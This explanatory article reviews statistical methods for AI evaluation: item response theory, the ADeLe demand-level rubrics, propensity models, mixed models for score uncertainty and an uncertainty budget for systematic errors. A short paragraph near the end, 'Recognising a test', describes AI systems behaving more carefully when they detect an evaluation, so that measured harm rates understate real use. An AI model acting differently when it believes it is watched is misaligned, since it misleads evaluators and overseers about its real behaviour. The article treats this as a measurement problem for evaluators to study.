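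Claims about the pace of progress need equal steps. Suppose that successive models score 50%, 80% and 95%. The second gain is smaller than the first in percentage points (15 against 30) but slightly larger in log-odds (1.56 against 1.39). Anyone who claims from such scores that AI progress is accelerating has to justify the choice of scale.

Estimates of expected harm need true proportions. If one system makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of 10,000 uses and another in 2%, the difference is 100 mistakes, and an insurer or regulator can weigh that number against the cost of preventing them. A ranking of the two systems would be the same if the rates were 1% and 50%.

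## How is a hidden capability or tendency estimated from test answers?

A percentage score depends on both the system and the questions. If a developer replaces the easier half of a test with harder questions, the score falls even though the system has not changed. Evaluators can use item response theory (IRT) to try to separate the two influences by finding the system abilities and question difficulties that best account for the pattern of right and wrong answers.

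### From odds to ability

The Rasch model, in which the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty, is also called the one-parameter model, because it describes each item by a single number. It follows from the assumption that one system's advantage over another multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every item. With θ for ability and b for difficulty, the probability of success is:

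p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)) = σ(θ − b)

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% at 0, about 73% at 1 and about 95% at 3.

Real items also differ in how sharply they separate weak systems from strong ones. The two-parameter model adds a *discrimination*, a:

p = σ(a(θ − b))

Suppose a system's ability is one unit above an item's difficulty. Its chance of success is 57% if the discrimination is 0.3, 73% if it is 1 and 95% if it is 3. An item with very low discrimination provides little information about ability. If the estimated discrimination is negative, strong systems fail the item more often than weak ones, often because the answer key is wrong.

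An evaluator estimates a system's ability, θ, by finding the value that makes the observed answers most probable. For example, a system might answer items of difficulty −1 and 0 correctly and an item of difficulty 1 incorrectly. For each candidate value of θ, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities of these three results.

| Ability | First item right | Second item right | Third item wrong | Product |
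|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.267 |
| 0.8 | 0.858 | 0.690 | 0.550 | 0.326 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.226 |

The product, called the likelihood, is highest at an ability of about 0.8. A quicker way to find this value is to use the slope of the log-likelihood, which is the number of right answers minus the expected number. The likelihood peaks where these two numbers are equal. At an ability of 0.8, the expected number is 0.858 + 0.690 + 0.450, or almost exactly 2.

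In the one-parameter model, the estimate therefore depends only on the number of correct answers, so a system that got the first and third items right would also have an estimated ability of 0.8. In the two-parameter model, each correct answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination. If the third item has a discrimination of 2 and the others 1, a system that fails only the third item has an estimated ability of about 0.5, while one that fails only the second has about 1.3.

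A system that answers everything correctly has no finite ability estimate, because a higher ability always fits its answers better. Three answers are far too few for a useful result, since the estimate of 0.8 has a standard error of about 1.3.

In practice, the evaluator doesn't know the difficulties either and has to estimate them from the same table of results. AI evaluators often have few test takers and many items, the reverse of what is usual in psychology. Truong and Koyejo list a table for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with 48 models and 12,257 items. Fitting the two-parameter model to it means estimating two numbers for each item from 48 answers. For WebArena, a test of web navigation, there are only 14 systems, and an item that all 14 fail has no finite difficulty estimate.

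IRT is better than raw percentages for comparing models that have attempted different sets of problems. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, has grown over time, so older models have attempted only 713 or 880 of its 1,055 problems. Comparing their raw percentages with those of newer models would be unfair if the later problems were harder. An IRT model can use the problems both groups attempted to place them on one scale, provided those problems have not since leaked into training data.

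### The assumptions, and how AI systems strain them

In these models, a single ability explains success on all the items. That assumption fails if, say, some algebra questions also need a lot of reading and systems differ in how well they read. Multidimensional versions estimate several abilities for each system, but they need more data, and someone has to decide what each dimension means.

The models also assume that answers are independent once ability is known. If a system of a given ability has a 70% chance of getting one item right and a 50% chance on another, it should get both right 35% of the time. Items that share a passage or draw on the same memorized web page violate this assumption. Suppose the system in the example above got its second item right only because it had memorized a page that also answered the first. The second correct answer adds no evidence of ability, and dropping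 that item lowers the estimate from 0.8 to 0.

Standard estimation also assumes that each system's answers are separate evidence about the items. But many models are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, others have learned from a stronger model's outputs, and developers train on much of the same text. Such models may share mistakes that their abilities don't explain. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 equally able models attempt an item and that the correlation between any two of their results is 0.1. Their results would estimate the item's difficulty only about as precisely as those of nine unrelated models. Evaluators could estimate the real correlation by checking whether related models fail the same items more often than the IRT model predicts.

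Shared training data can also distort the difficulty estimates. If a hard question and its answer appear on a popular website, most models will get it right, and the IRT model will assign it a low difficulty. A model that has not seen the website and gets the question wrong will then seem to have failed an easy question.

### Factor models

Evaluators often have only one score per benchmark, not the answers to individual items. Factor models are the counterpart of IRT for such data. With a single factor, the score of system i on benchmark j is:

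score = mⱼ + λⱼfᵢ + error

Here mⱼ is the benchmark's average score, fᵢ is the system's hidden capability, or factor, and λⱼ, the *loading*, is how strongly the benchmark depends on that capability. If the scores and the factor are standardized, two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. When one factor can't reproduce the observed correlations, the analyst adds another. The relation is linear, so it works badly when scores approach 100% and have no room to rise.

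Researchers have disagreed about how many factors language models have. According to the ADeLe Team, a group that advocates a different method, Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), a separate analysis that year found one, and Epoch AI, a research group, found two in 2025. The ADeLe Team attributes the disagreement to changing populations of models and narrow sets of benchmarks. Factor analysis can detect a capability only if systems differ in it. If every model in a sample reads English equally well, reading will not appear as a factor even if every benchmark requires it. The number of factors therefore describes how the models in a sample vary, not how many capabilities each model has.

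### Difficulty from a population or from the item

IRT depends on the population in a similar way. Its scale has no true zero, so an analyst has to choose one, often by setting the average ability to 0. Suppose this year's systems are all about equally able and half of them solve an item, so its difficulty is 0. If 88% of next year's systems solve it and the analyst again sets the average ability to 0, the difficulty becomes −2, although the item is the same.

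The ADeLe Team makes this objection to an index that Epoch AI derived in late 2025 by applying IRT to models and benchmarks. The objection applies most strongly to analyses that start afresh each time. Psychometricians usually keep the scale steady by fixing the difficulties of some items that both old and new test takers answer. This works only while those items stay equally difficult, which is hard to guarantee once they are public.

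Alternatively, an evaluator can judge how demanding an item is by reading it. Using a rubric, they might rate a question as requiring undergraduate chemistry, whether or not any AI system can answer it. They can then estimate one system's ability without data on any other system and predict success on an item that no system has tried. However, the difficulty rating depends on the evaluator's judgement, which may miss what makes the item hard for a machine.

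### Eighteen rubrics

The most developed version of this approach is in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). The paper sets out 18 rubrics, each describing demand levels from 0 (none) to 5 or above, with three example items per level. Eleven cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are *volume*, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, and *atypicality*, which is how unlikely the item is to have appeared elsewhere. A classic test of whether someone understands that another person holds a false belief might be level 4 for modelling other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

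GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. As a check, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 items, with three raters for each, and settled their larger differences in discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is generally considered good. Before the discussion, the raters' agreement with each other had averaged 0.83. This is good evidence that the rubrics are usable, though the raters were not independent of the project, and it doesn't show that the levels correspond to what is difficult for an AI system.

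Zhou and colleagues estimate a system's ability on one dimension in three steps:

1. At each level of that dimension, they keep only the items on which no other demand is higher.
2. They calculate the system's success rate at each level.
3. They fit a logistic curve to these rates, and the ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

For Llama-3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta, about 3,800 items passed the filter for knowledge of natural sciences. The model got 62% of them right, and its ability was estimated at 4.3. Repeating the 699 items at level 5 until they dominated the test would bring its overall score below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its estimated ability.

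Doing this for all 18 dimensions gives a *capability profile*. Suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four dimensions and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because the task's demand on the second dimension exceeds its ability, and its surplus on the third will not help. Among the 15 language models in the study, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason step by step did better on logical and quantitative reasoning and, more surprisingly, on modelling other minds, although only about 300 items tested this last ability.

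The estimates are least reliable for the strongest systems. Some still succeeded on more than half of the level-5 items, so their data never reached the 50% point. Zhou and colleagues make the fitted curve come down by adding an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and giving it half of the total weight. An ability of 5.5 is therefore an extrapolation that depends partly on this choice. Zhou and colleagues list the scarcity of items at level 5 and above as a limitation.

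### Predicting success on new items

To test whether demand levels are useful for prediction, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate *assessor* for each of the 15 models to estimate that model's chance of success on an item. Each assessor was a random forest (a collection of decision trees) that used the item's 18 demand levels and how hard the item was to guess. They compared the assessors with random forests that used word embeddings (numbers that represent the text) and with a small Llama model fine-tuned on the questions.

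The table shows each method's average AUROC, which is the chance that the assessor gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Items to predict | Demand levels | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
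| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, predictions from the demand levels were no more accurate than those from the fine-tuned model, but they required far less training. For one system, training took four seconds on a laptop processor, against 300 hours on a graphics processor. The demand levels gave more accurate predictions only on new material, which matters more to someone deciding whether to deploy a system. Their probabilities were also closer to the actual success rates, with an average error of 0.04 on new benchmarks against 0.12 for the fine-tuned model. Their predictive performance was still lower on new material than on familiar tasks, and it fell most for the reasoning models, dropping from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1.

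These results support the annotations more than they support the capability profiles, because the assessor learns directly from a system's past successes and failures without using its 18 abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the dimensions predict success almost as well as all of them, so the results don't show that language models have 18 separate capabilities.

*Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of that version, reports that predictions are about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, "even on tasks that are unfamiliar". That figure is very close to the two models' AUROCs on familiar tasks, 0.88 and 0.87. If it comes from those AUROCs, it isn't the share of correct predictions and doesn't apply to unfamiliar tasks.

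### Is level 6 twice as demanding as level 3?

Zhou and colleagues say that their levels form ratio scales, with a true zero, so that an item at level 6 has double the demand of one at level 3. But they set the levels by how rarely people succeed, with each level standing for a roughly tenfold change. By that measure, success at level 6 is about a thousand times as rare as success at level 3, rather than twice as rare.

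The claim could still hold for the exponent. Suppose a task needs two unrelated skills, each of which one person in 1,000 has. Only one person in a million has both, so the exponent rises from 3 to 6. Combining unrelated demands adds their exponents, just as laying rods end to end adds their lengths, and a task that everyone can do has an exponent of zero.

For levels to work this way, level 0 would have to be that zero, but the paper gives two rules that put the zero in different places. Under the first rule, about one person in 10^(level − 1) solves the item, so everyone solves items at level 1. The exponents for levels 3 and 6 are then 2 and 5, which makes level 6 2.5 times as demanding as level 3 rather than twice. Under the second rule, a sample of 10^level people should contain at least one correct answer 95% of the time. About 0.3% of people then solve an item at level 3 and 0.0003%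 solve one at level 6, so the ratio of the exponents is about 2.2, which also differs from 2.

Zhou and colleagues also explain doubling the level as halving the log-odds of success, which is inconsistent with their own curves. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1 and an ability of 4.3, the log-odds are 1.3 at level 3 and −1.7 at level 6. If positive log-odds halved with each doubling of the level, they would never become negative, so the probability of success would never drop below 50%, and no system would have an ability as the paper defines it.

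A more basic problem is that nobody measured these human success rates. The tenfold rule began as a rough fit to levels of education, and Zhou and colleagues extended it to the other dimensions as a rule of thumb. GPT-4o then chose a whole number from a verbal description. The predictive results can't make up for the missing measurements, because a decision tree only checks whether a level is above some threshold. Relabelling levels 0 to 5 as 0, 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 would produce the same predictions.

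It therefore seems safest to treat the levels as ordinal. Most of the method still works, since an evaluator can order items by demand, see where a system begins to fail and train an assessor. However, ordinal levels do not justify statements such as "twice the reasoning ability". They also do not justify comparing a 4 in reasoning with a 4 in chemistry, unless someone tests how rare each is.

The human reference also limits how far the scale can extend. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric for items from level 5 to level 10 and beyond. Under the sampling rule, level 10 requires a sample of ten billion people, which is more than exist. The method therefore depends on an imagined population of humans instead of a population of AI systems.

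### Newer versions and a workplace application

The ADeLe Team calls its first version limited because it dates from March 2025 and much stronger models have come out since. On the project's site, *ADeLe v1.0* (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence), the team invites other researchers to submit results, annotate more benchmarks and add dimensions or levels.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, applied the method with a different set of 18 capabilities, including memory and executive control. They profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees in six occupational domains how important each capability was for their work. The systems' results varied more between capabilities than between model families, and the employees' activities drew on a similar core of capabilities.

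They make weaker claims about their levels than Zhou and colleagues do. They define the levels within each capability, guided "intuitively" by how many people would reach them. They also stress that employees reported the relative importance of each capability, not the level the job requires. A suitability score could therefore be high even when one capability falls short of what the job needs, and they recommend using the scores only to choose what to pilot.

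Prunty and colleagues also consider whether it is circular for a language model to rate the items that other language models then attempt. They reply that the annotating model only applies a rubric that human experts wrote. This answers the circularity objection, but a model may still misjudge the demands of a problem it cannot solve.

### Why tendencies need a different curve

In all the models so far, more ability never lowers the chance of success, but a stronger *propensity*, or tendency to behave in a certain way, often can. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless system takes the third option and a very cautious one takes the first, so both fail. A curve that only rises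 or only falls with risk aversion therefore can't describe the chance of success.

They therefore give each item an *ideal band*, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and multiply two logistic curves:

p = A × σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ))

θ is now the system's propensity, such as its risk aversion. The first curve falls when the propensity is too low, and the second falls when it is too high. Psychologists have used such hill-shaped models for attitudes since at least the 1980s.

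Simply multiplying the two curves gives a system in the middle of the band too low a chance of success, especially when the band is narrow. With a slope of 1, the system would succeed 91% of the time if the band runs from −2 to 4, but only 39% if it runs from 0 to 1. An unbiased system should succeed even on an item with a narrow band, because a narrow band should mean only that the item tolerates little bias. For example, suppose a system has to choose the pot with more money, and the red pot holds $100. If the blue pot holds $101, even a slight preference for red leads to a mistake, while at $200 only a strong preference does. A system with no colour preference should get both right.

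Romero-Alvarado and colleagues correct this with two adjustments, in which r is half the width of the band and a is the ordinary slope:

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

A = 1 / σ(a′r)²

The first makes the curve steeper when the band is narrow, and the second raises its peak to exactly 1. For the band from −2 to 4 with a slope of 1:

1. Half the width is r = 3, so a′ = e^(1/3), or about 1.396.
2. Then a′r is about 4.19, σ(4.19) is about 0.985 and A is about 1.031.
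3. At the midpoint, θ = 1, p = 1.031 × 0.985 × 0.985 = 1.
4. At either limit, one curve gives 0.5 and the other almost 1, so p is about 0.52.

At θ = 5, one unit outside the band, the probability of success is about 20%. Each limit, like difficulty in IRT, marks roughly the point where the chance of success is even. With a slope of 1, the probability at a limit is between 0.5 and 0.57 for any band width. The approximation is worse for gentle slopes. With a slope of 0.2 and a band four units wide, the probability at a limit is about 0.68.

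The ordinary two-parameter model is the special case in which u grows without limit, so no value of θ is too high. As the band widens, e^(1/r) approaches 1 and a′ approaches a. A and the second curve also approach 1, which leaves σ(a(θ − l)), the two-parameter model with difficulty l. Removing the lower limit instead leaves a curve that only falls as θ increases.

The model gives success a probability of 1 at the midpoint, so a failure there has a probability of 0. One careless mistake therefore rules out that value of θ, however well it fits the other answers. Setting the maximum probability of success slightly below 1 would avoid this problem.

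### What happened when models were told to be biased

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested ten models from six open-weight families, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. They studied four propensities: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, introversion and *ultracrepidarianism*, the tendency to give opinions on things one doesn't know about. They tested each propensity with about 350 multiple-choice questions, which were easy so that wrong answers would reflect bias more than lack of ability. For each question, they used GPT-4.1 to estimate which levels of bias, from −3 to +3, would still lead to the right choice.

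One question offers a researcher $500 for certain, $400 for certain or a 75.2% chance of $515. The first option is best, and the annotated band of risk aversion for choosing it runs from −1 to +3. A strongly risk-seeking system would gamble, but even an extremely cautious one would take the $500, so the upper limit of +3 is only the end of the rubric's scale. If +3 is entered as a real limit, the model predicts that a system at +3 picks the $500 only about 54% of the time. Entering no upper limit would describe such items more accurately.

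The researchers ran each model without instructions and with seven prompts that ranged from an absolute preference for risk to an absolute preference for certainty. They used similar sets of prompts for the other propensities. In most cases, the correlation between the level in the prompt and the estimated propensity was at least 0.9. The main exceptions were for introversion, where it was 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.12 for one of Nvidia's Nemotron models. The estimates therefore respond to a known change in behaviour, but because the prompts explicitly told the models how to choose, the results are weaker evidence that the instrument can detect a model's default tendencies.

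The estimates vary in quality. Without instructions, GPT-4o came out as fairly risk-seeking, at −1.34 with a standard error of 0.02. But the statistical model barely fits those answers, with a pseudo-R² of −0.03 where 1 is a perfect fit, so the small standard error is no reason to trust the estimate. For o1, under the prompt for extreme prudence, the estimated ultracrepidarianism was −13.68 with a standard error of 393, which is too large for the estimate to be informative.

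The researchers then tested whether propensities help predict success on other tasks. They used 360 reading questions, half of which had no answer in the text. A system that speaks beyond its knowledge should do badly on that half. Random forests that predicted success from the 18 capability demands had an average AUROC of about 0.68. Adding the items' annotated ultracrepidarianism demands raised this by just under 0.02, whether the prompts made the models diffident, neutral or overconfident.

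They repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks, including law school and civil service exams, none designed to measure a propensity. When the assessors had seen other items from the same benchmarks, adding propensity demands made almost no difference (0.0015). When one whole benchmark was new to them, the gain was 0.019, with an improvement for 10 of 12 models and a p-value of 0.007. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that p-value implies, because the test treats the 12 models as independent although they come from only four families.

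The assessors in these tests use the annotated demands of each item, not the propensity estimated for each model, so the tests show something narrower than the abstract's claim that propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on held-out tasks. A direct test would estimate a model's risk aversion on one set of questions and use that fixed estimate to predict its choices on another set. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks where a system acts by itself or deals with people, but have not yet tested this. They also note that a single number may not be enough for a system whose tendency varies, since two systems with the same average risk aversion could differ in how easily a prompt shifts them.

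## How uncertain is a score, and where do its errors come from?

Any score would change somewhat if an evaluator repeated the test, and the size of the change depends on whether the evaluator asks the same questions again or writes new ones of the same sort. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) builds its statistics on this difference and defines two quantities to estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is a system's performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is its performance on all potential questions similar to those, of which the benchmark is only a sample.

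Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and a system gets 75% right on average. It always solves 123 of the questions, never solves 23, and solves the other 54 half of the time. If one picks a question at random and lets the system try it once, the result (1 or 0) has a variance of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits such a variance in two with a standard result called the law of total variance:

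total variance = variance between questions + average variance within questions

0.1875 = 0.12 + 0.0675

The first part reflects how much the chance of success varies between questions. The second reflects the system's inconsistency on a single question. It comes entirely from the 54 questions (27% of the benchmark) that the system solves half of the time, each of which has a variance of 0.25.

With K tries at each of N questions, the 95% margins of error are:

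wider population: 1.96 × √((0.12 + 0.0675/K) / N)

fixed benchmark: 1.96 × √((0.0675/K) / N)

| Tries per question | Margin for the fixed benchmark | Margin for the wider population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 points | 6.0 points |
| 10 | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.8 points |

Repeating the same 200 questions soon stops improving the estimate for the wider population of questions, because those 200 may happen to be easier or harder than most. With 2,000 tries, an evaluator would get a margin of 1.9 points by asking 2,000 different questions once each. But somebody has to write those questions, whereas a rerun takes only computing time.

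The fixed benchmark is the right target when the questions themselves matter, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test whose questions are public. Most people who quote a score mean it to apply to a wider population of questions, and then an interval that counts only reruns is far too narrow. In the 200-question example, it would be 1.1 points instead of 4.9. But nobody has listed that wider population, and the formula assumes that the 200 questions are a random sample from it. Few benchmarks are random samples, according to Bean and colleagues.

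Comparing two systems on the same questions is easier than these margins suggest, because a hard question tends to be hard for both. The variance of the difference between systems A and B is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), and subtracting the covariance removes much of the effect of question choice. Wang works this out for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and two models that solve about half of them. Without pairing, the models have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing the answers reduces this to about 8 points, and also averaging over many tries reduces it to between 2 and 4.

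### Mixed models

Keller and colleagues recommend analysing all the systems and questions together with a *generalized linear mixed model*. A simple version has four steps:

1. Treat each try as a success or failure, with a probability p of success.
2. Convert p to log-odds. These can take any value, so adding effects together can never produce a probability below 0 or above 1.
3. Give each system its own number, called a *fixed effect* because the analyst wants to know about these particular systems.
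4. Give each question a number too, but treat it as a draw from a bell curve with a mean of 0. This is a *random effect*, and the analyst estimates the spread s of the curve.

log(p / (1 − p)) = systemᵢ + questionⱼ, where questionⱼ ~ Normal(0, s²)

This is the Rasch model with easiness in place of difficulty, plus an assumption about how difficulties are distributed. The assumption lets an analyst predict how a system will do on questions that nobody has written yet, by averaging its chance of success over that distribution. The analyst has to average the probabilities and not the difficulties, because the two methods give different results. A system with an ability of 1 has an average chance of 65% over three questions of difficulty −2, 0 and 2, but a 73% chance on a question of their average difficulty, 0.

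Random effects also keep the analyst from reading too much into a few tries. Suppose the system above fails a question twice in a row. Its observed success rate is 0%, but two failures are weak evidence, so the model moves the estimate towards the overall average. A simplified calculation gives the question's own result a weight of 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.0675/2), or 0.78, which makes the estimate about 16%. After ten failures in ten tries, it would be about 4%. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls this partial pooling and uses it for data with several levels, where tries belong to questions, questions to subjects and subjects to broader domains. The paper recommends it particularly for expensive agent tests with fewer than 20 results each.

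Random effects can also be assigned to the documents that questions are about. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares language models on yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers, with a random effect for each paper. Four models did not differ significantly from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. This doesn't show that they are equally good, since a test can miss a real difference.

### What NIST found

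Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond. For generalized accuracy, the methods gave similar estimates, but their intervals differed. The mixed model gave the narrowest intervals, averaging several tries per question gave wider ones, and the simple average with its textbook standard error gave the widest. For benchmark accuracy, the simple method's intervals were much too wide, because they include a sampling error that does not exist when the questions are fixed. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not in the wider population of questions.

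Chemistry questions were estimated to be harder for these models than physics or biology questions. The question writers had labelled each question at one of three levels, from hard undergraduate to expert, but the labels had little relation to the estimated difficulty for the models, and the median was near zero at all three levels. People and models may find different questions hard, or the labels may be poor even for people, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

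Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks show why it helps to separate the variance between questions from the variance between tries on the same question. Models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, they were more consistent on any one question but varied more from question to question. For a single model with right-or-wrong answers and an 83% average, the two variances must add up to 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14, so one is higher when the other is lower. Extra tries therefore narrow the interval around the score more for Formal Fallacies, while the score on the table problems depends more on which questions the benchmark includes.

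The mixed model gets its narrower intervals by making extra assumptions, such as that question difficulties follow a bell curve and that effects add up on the log-odds scale. An analyst can plot the estimated difficulties to see whether they form a single hump, or simulate data from the fitted model and compare them with the real results. NIST found that a well-specified model gives about the same accuracy as a plain average, so a large gap between the two is a warning that the model may be misspecified. Analysts can also fit rival models and see which predicts better. When AISI analysed results from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, success rates clustered in two groups, and a model that allowed for extra variation fitted better than the standard one. None of these checks can show that the questions were a fair sample.

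### Errors that more questions do not reduce

Averaging reduces random errors, which change from one repetition to the next, but not systematic errors, which stay the same. If an evaluator uses one badly worded prompt for every question, adding questions narrows the confidence interval around the wrong average without reducing the error the prompt causes.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) showed this with 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers that AI judges compared. Messing took the average over three judges and five prompts as the correct result, then calculated ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt. The intervals contained the correct result about as often as they should with samples of 100 pairs, but only 78% of the time with samples of 2,000.

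**Prompt and format.** Wording can change how a model interprets a task, and formatting can change whether the scoring program recognises its answer. On MMLU, Messing found that average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and prompts accounted for under 3% of the variance of the mean. He excluded a fifth prompt, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter and had many responses cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%. For AILuminate, a safety benchmark scored by AI judges, the choice of judge and its interactions with items and prompts accounted for 73% of the variance, while wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%. Evaluators therefore need to find out which source dominates in their own test before averaging over it.

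**Tools and computing resources.** An agent can fail because its software runs out of memory or time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents carry out tasks through a computer's command line, differed by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and least generous resources. The scores of leading models often differ by less than that. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at the benchmark's 89 tasks by 17 models with six scaffolds, and found that a model's score relative to other models varied between scaffolds with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's intervals, which account only for variation between reruns, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once he allowed for variation between tasks and scaffolds, no pair was clearly separate.

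Rerunning the same evaluation can also change its score a good deal. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation was over 1.5 points even when models always chose the most likely token. If the 500 tasks vary independently, that implies a within-task variance of at least 0.11, well above the 0.0675 in the example.

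**Compute budget.** Long tasks use more tokens, so a token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and a failure may only mean that the model ran out of tokens. AISI tested models on a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and none could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. According to The Decoder, AISI also found that success on software engineering tasks rose by about 25% when the budget went from one million to ten million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* concludes that evaluators need large budgets to find out what recent models can do. The size of the error depends on how far the evaluator's budget falls short of what a real user or attacker would use.

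**Contamination.** If a model has seen some of the questions in training, it may remember the answers. Suppose it would get 70% right on unseen questions but has memorized the answers to a tenth of the benchmark. Its score is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 73%, which is 3 points too high, and adding questions from the same leaked source would not reduce the error. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES, an international network whose ten members include the EU, UK and US, advises keeping questions or answers private. The guidance gives no typical size for the error, and evaluators outside the company that trained a model can rarely inspect the training data to estimate one.

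**Weak elicitation.** An unsuitable prompt makes the score too low, but trying many prompts can make it too high. If ten prompts are equally good and an evaluator runs the 200 questions once with each, the best score will be about 2.8 points too high on average, by luck alone. NAAIMES calls tuning on the questions used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the questions for the final test, though a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. Using only 50 of the 200 questions for the final test, with one try each, widens the margin for the wider population from 6 points to 12.

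**Faulty answer keys** lower the scores of strong systems most, because those systems correctly answer more of the questions that are then marked wrong. Suppose 5% of the keys on a four-option test are wrong. A system that knows 95% of the true answers scores about 90%, while one that knows 50% scores about 48%, so the gap shrinks from 45 points to 42. To find faulty questions, Truong and Koyejo look for those on which strong models do worse than weak ones. They report that across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the 50 most suspicious questions had genuine faults. That figure measures how well the search works and gives little indication of how many questions in a typical benchmark are faulty.

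Errors in an answer key can distort other measurements even more than accuracy. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission from researchers at Princeton University, describes grading errors in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. When the key was wrong, an agent that was rightly confident in its answer looked overconfident. The submission reports that on a checked subset of tasks, agents scored better at predicting their own success in almost every case.

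**Recognising a test.** A system may behave differently when its input suggests that it is being evaluated. If it is more careful in tests, the measured rate of harmful behaviour will underestimate the rate in ordinary use. Adding more questions with the same cues would not reduce this error. Evaluators can check a model's output for remarks about being tested, but NAAIMES warns that the absence of such remarks does not rule out recognition, and it describes measuring unstated recognition as an open research problem.

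### An uncertainty budget

Metrologists handle a mixture of errors like this with an *uncertainty budget*. They list every source of error they can think of, correct the score for any known bias, and give each source a *standard uncertainty*, which is the standard deviation of the error that remains. Some of these figures come from repeated measurements and others from judgement or earlier studies. If only the range of an error is known and all values in it seem equally likely, its standard uncertainty is half the width of the range divided by √3. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared standard uncertainties.

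The table is an illustrative error budget for a coding agent that scores 75% on 200 tasks with ten tries each. It uses the variances from the worked example and borrows error sizes from other benchmarks, which an evaluator would have to replace with their own measurements.

| Source of error | Standard uncertainty | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | 2.4 points | Variance of 0.12 between tasks |
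| Variation between tries | 0.6 | Variance of 0.0675 within tasks |
| Prompt wording | 0.4 | Range of 1.4 points on MMLU |
| Computing resources | 1.7 | Range of 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| Scaffold | 3.5 | Spread on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| Faulty answer keys | 0.9 | Assumed loss of 0 to 3 points |
| Contamination | Unknown | Raises the score |
| Weak elicitation | Unknown | Usually lowers the score |
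| Recognising a test | Unknown | Could do either |

The faulty keys lowered the agent's score by between 0 and 3 points, so the evaluator adds 1.5, which turns the indication of 75% into an outcome of 76.5%. The six known uncertainties combine to 4.7 points, giving a 95% margin of about 9 points, up from 4.9 when the margin included only tasks and tries.

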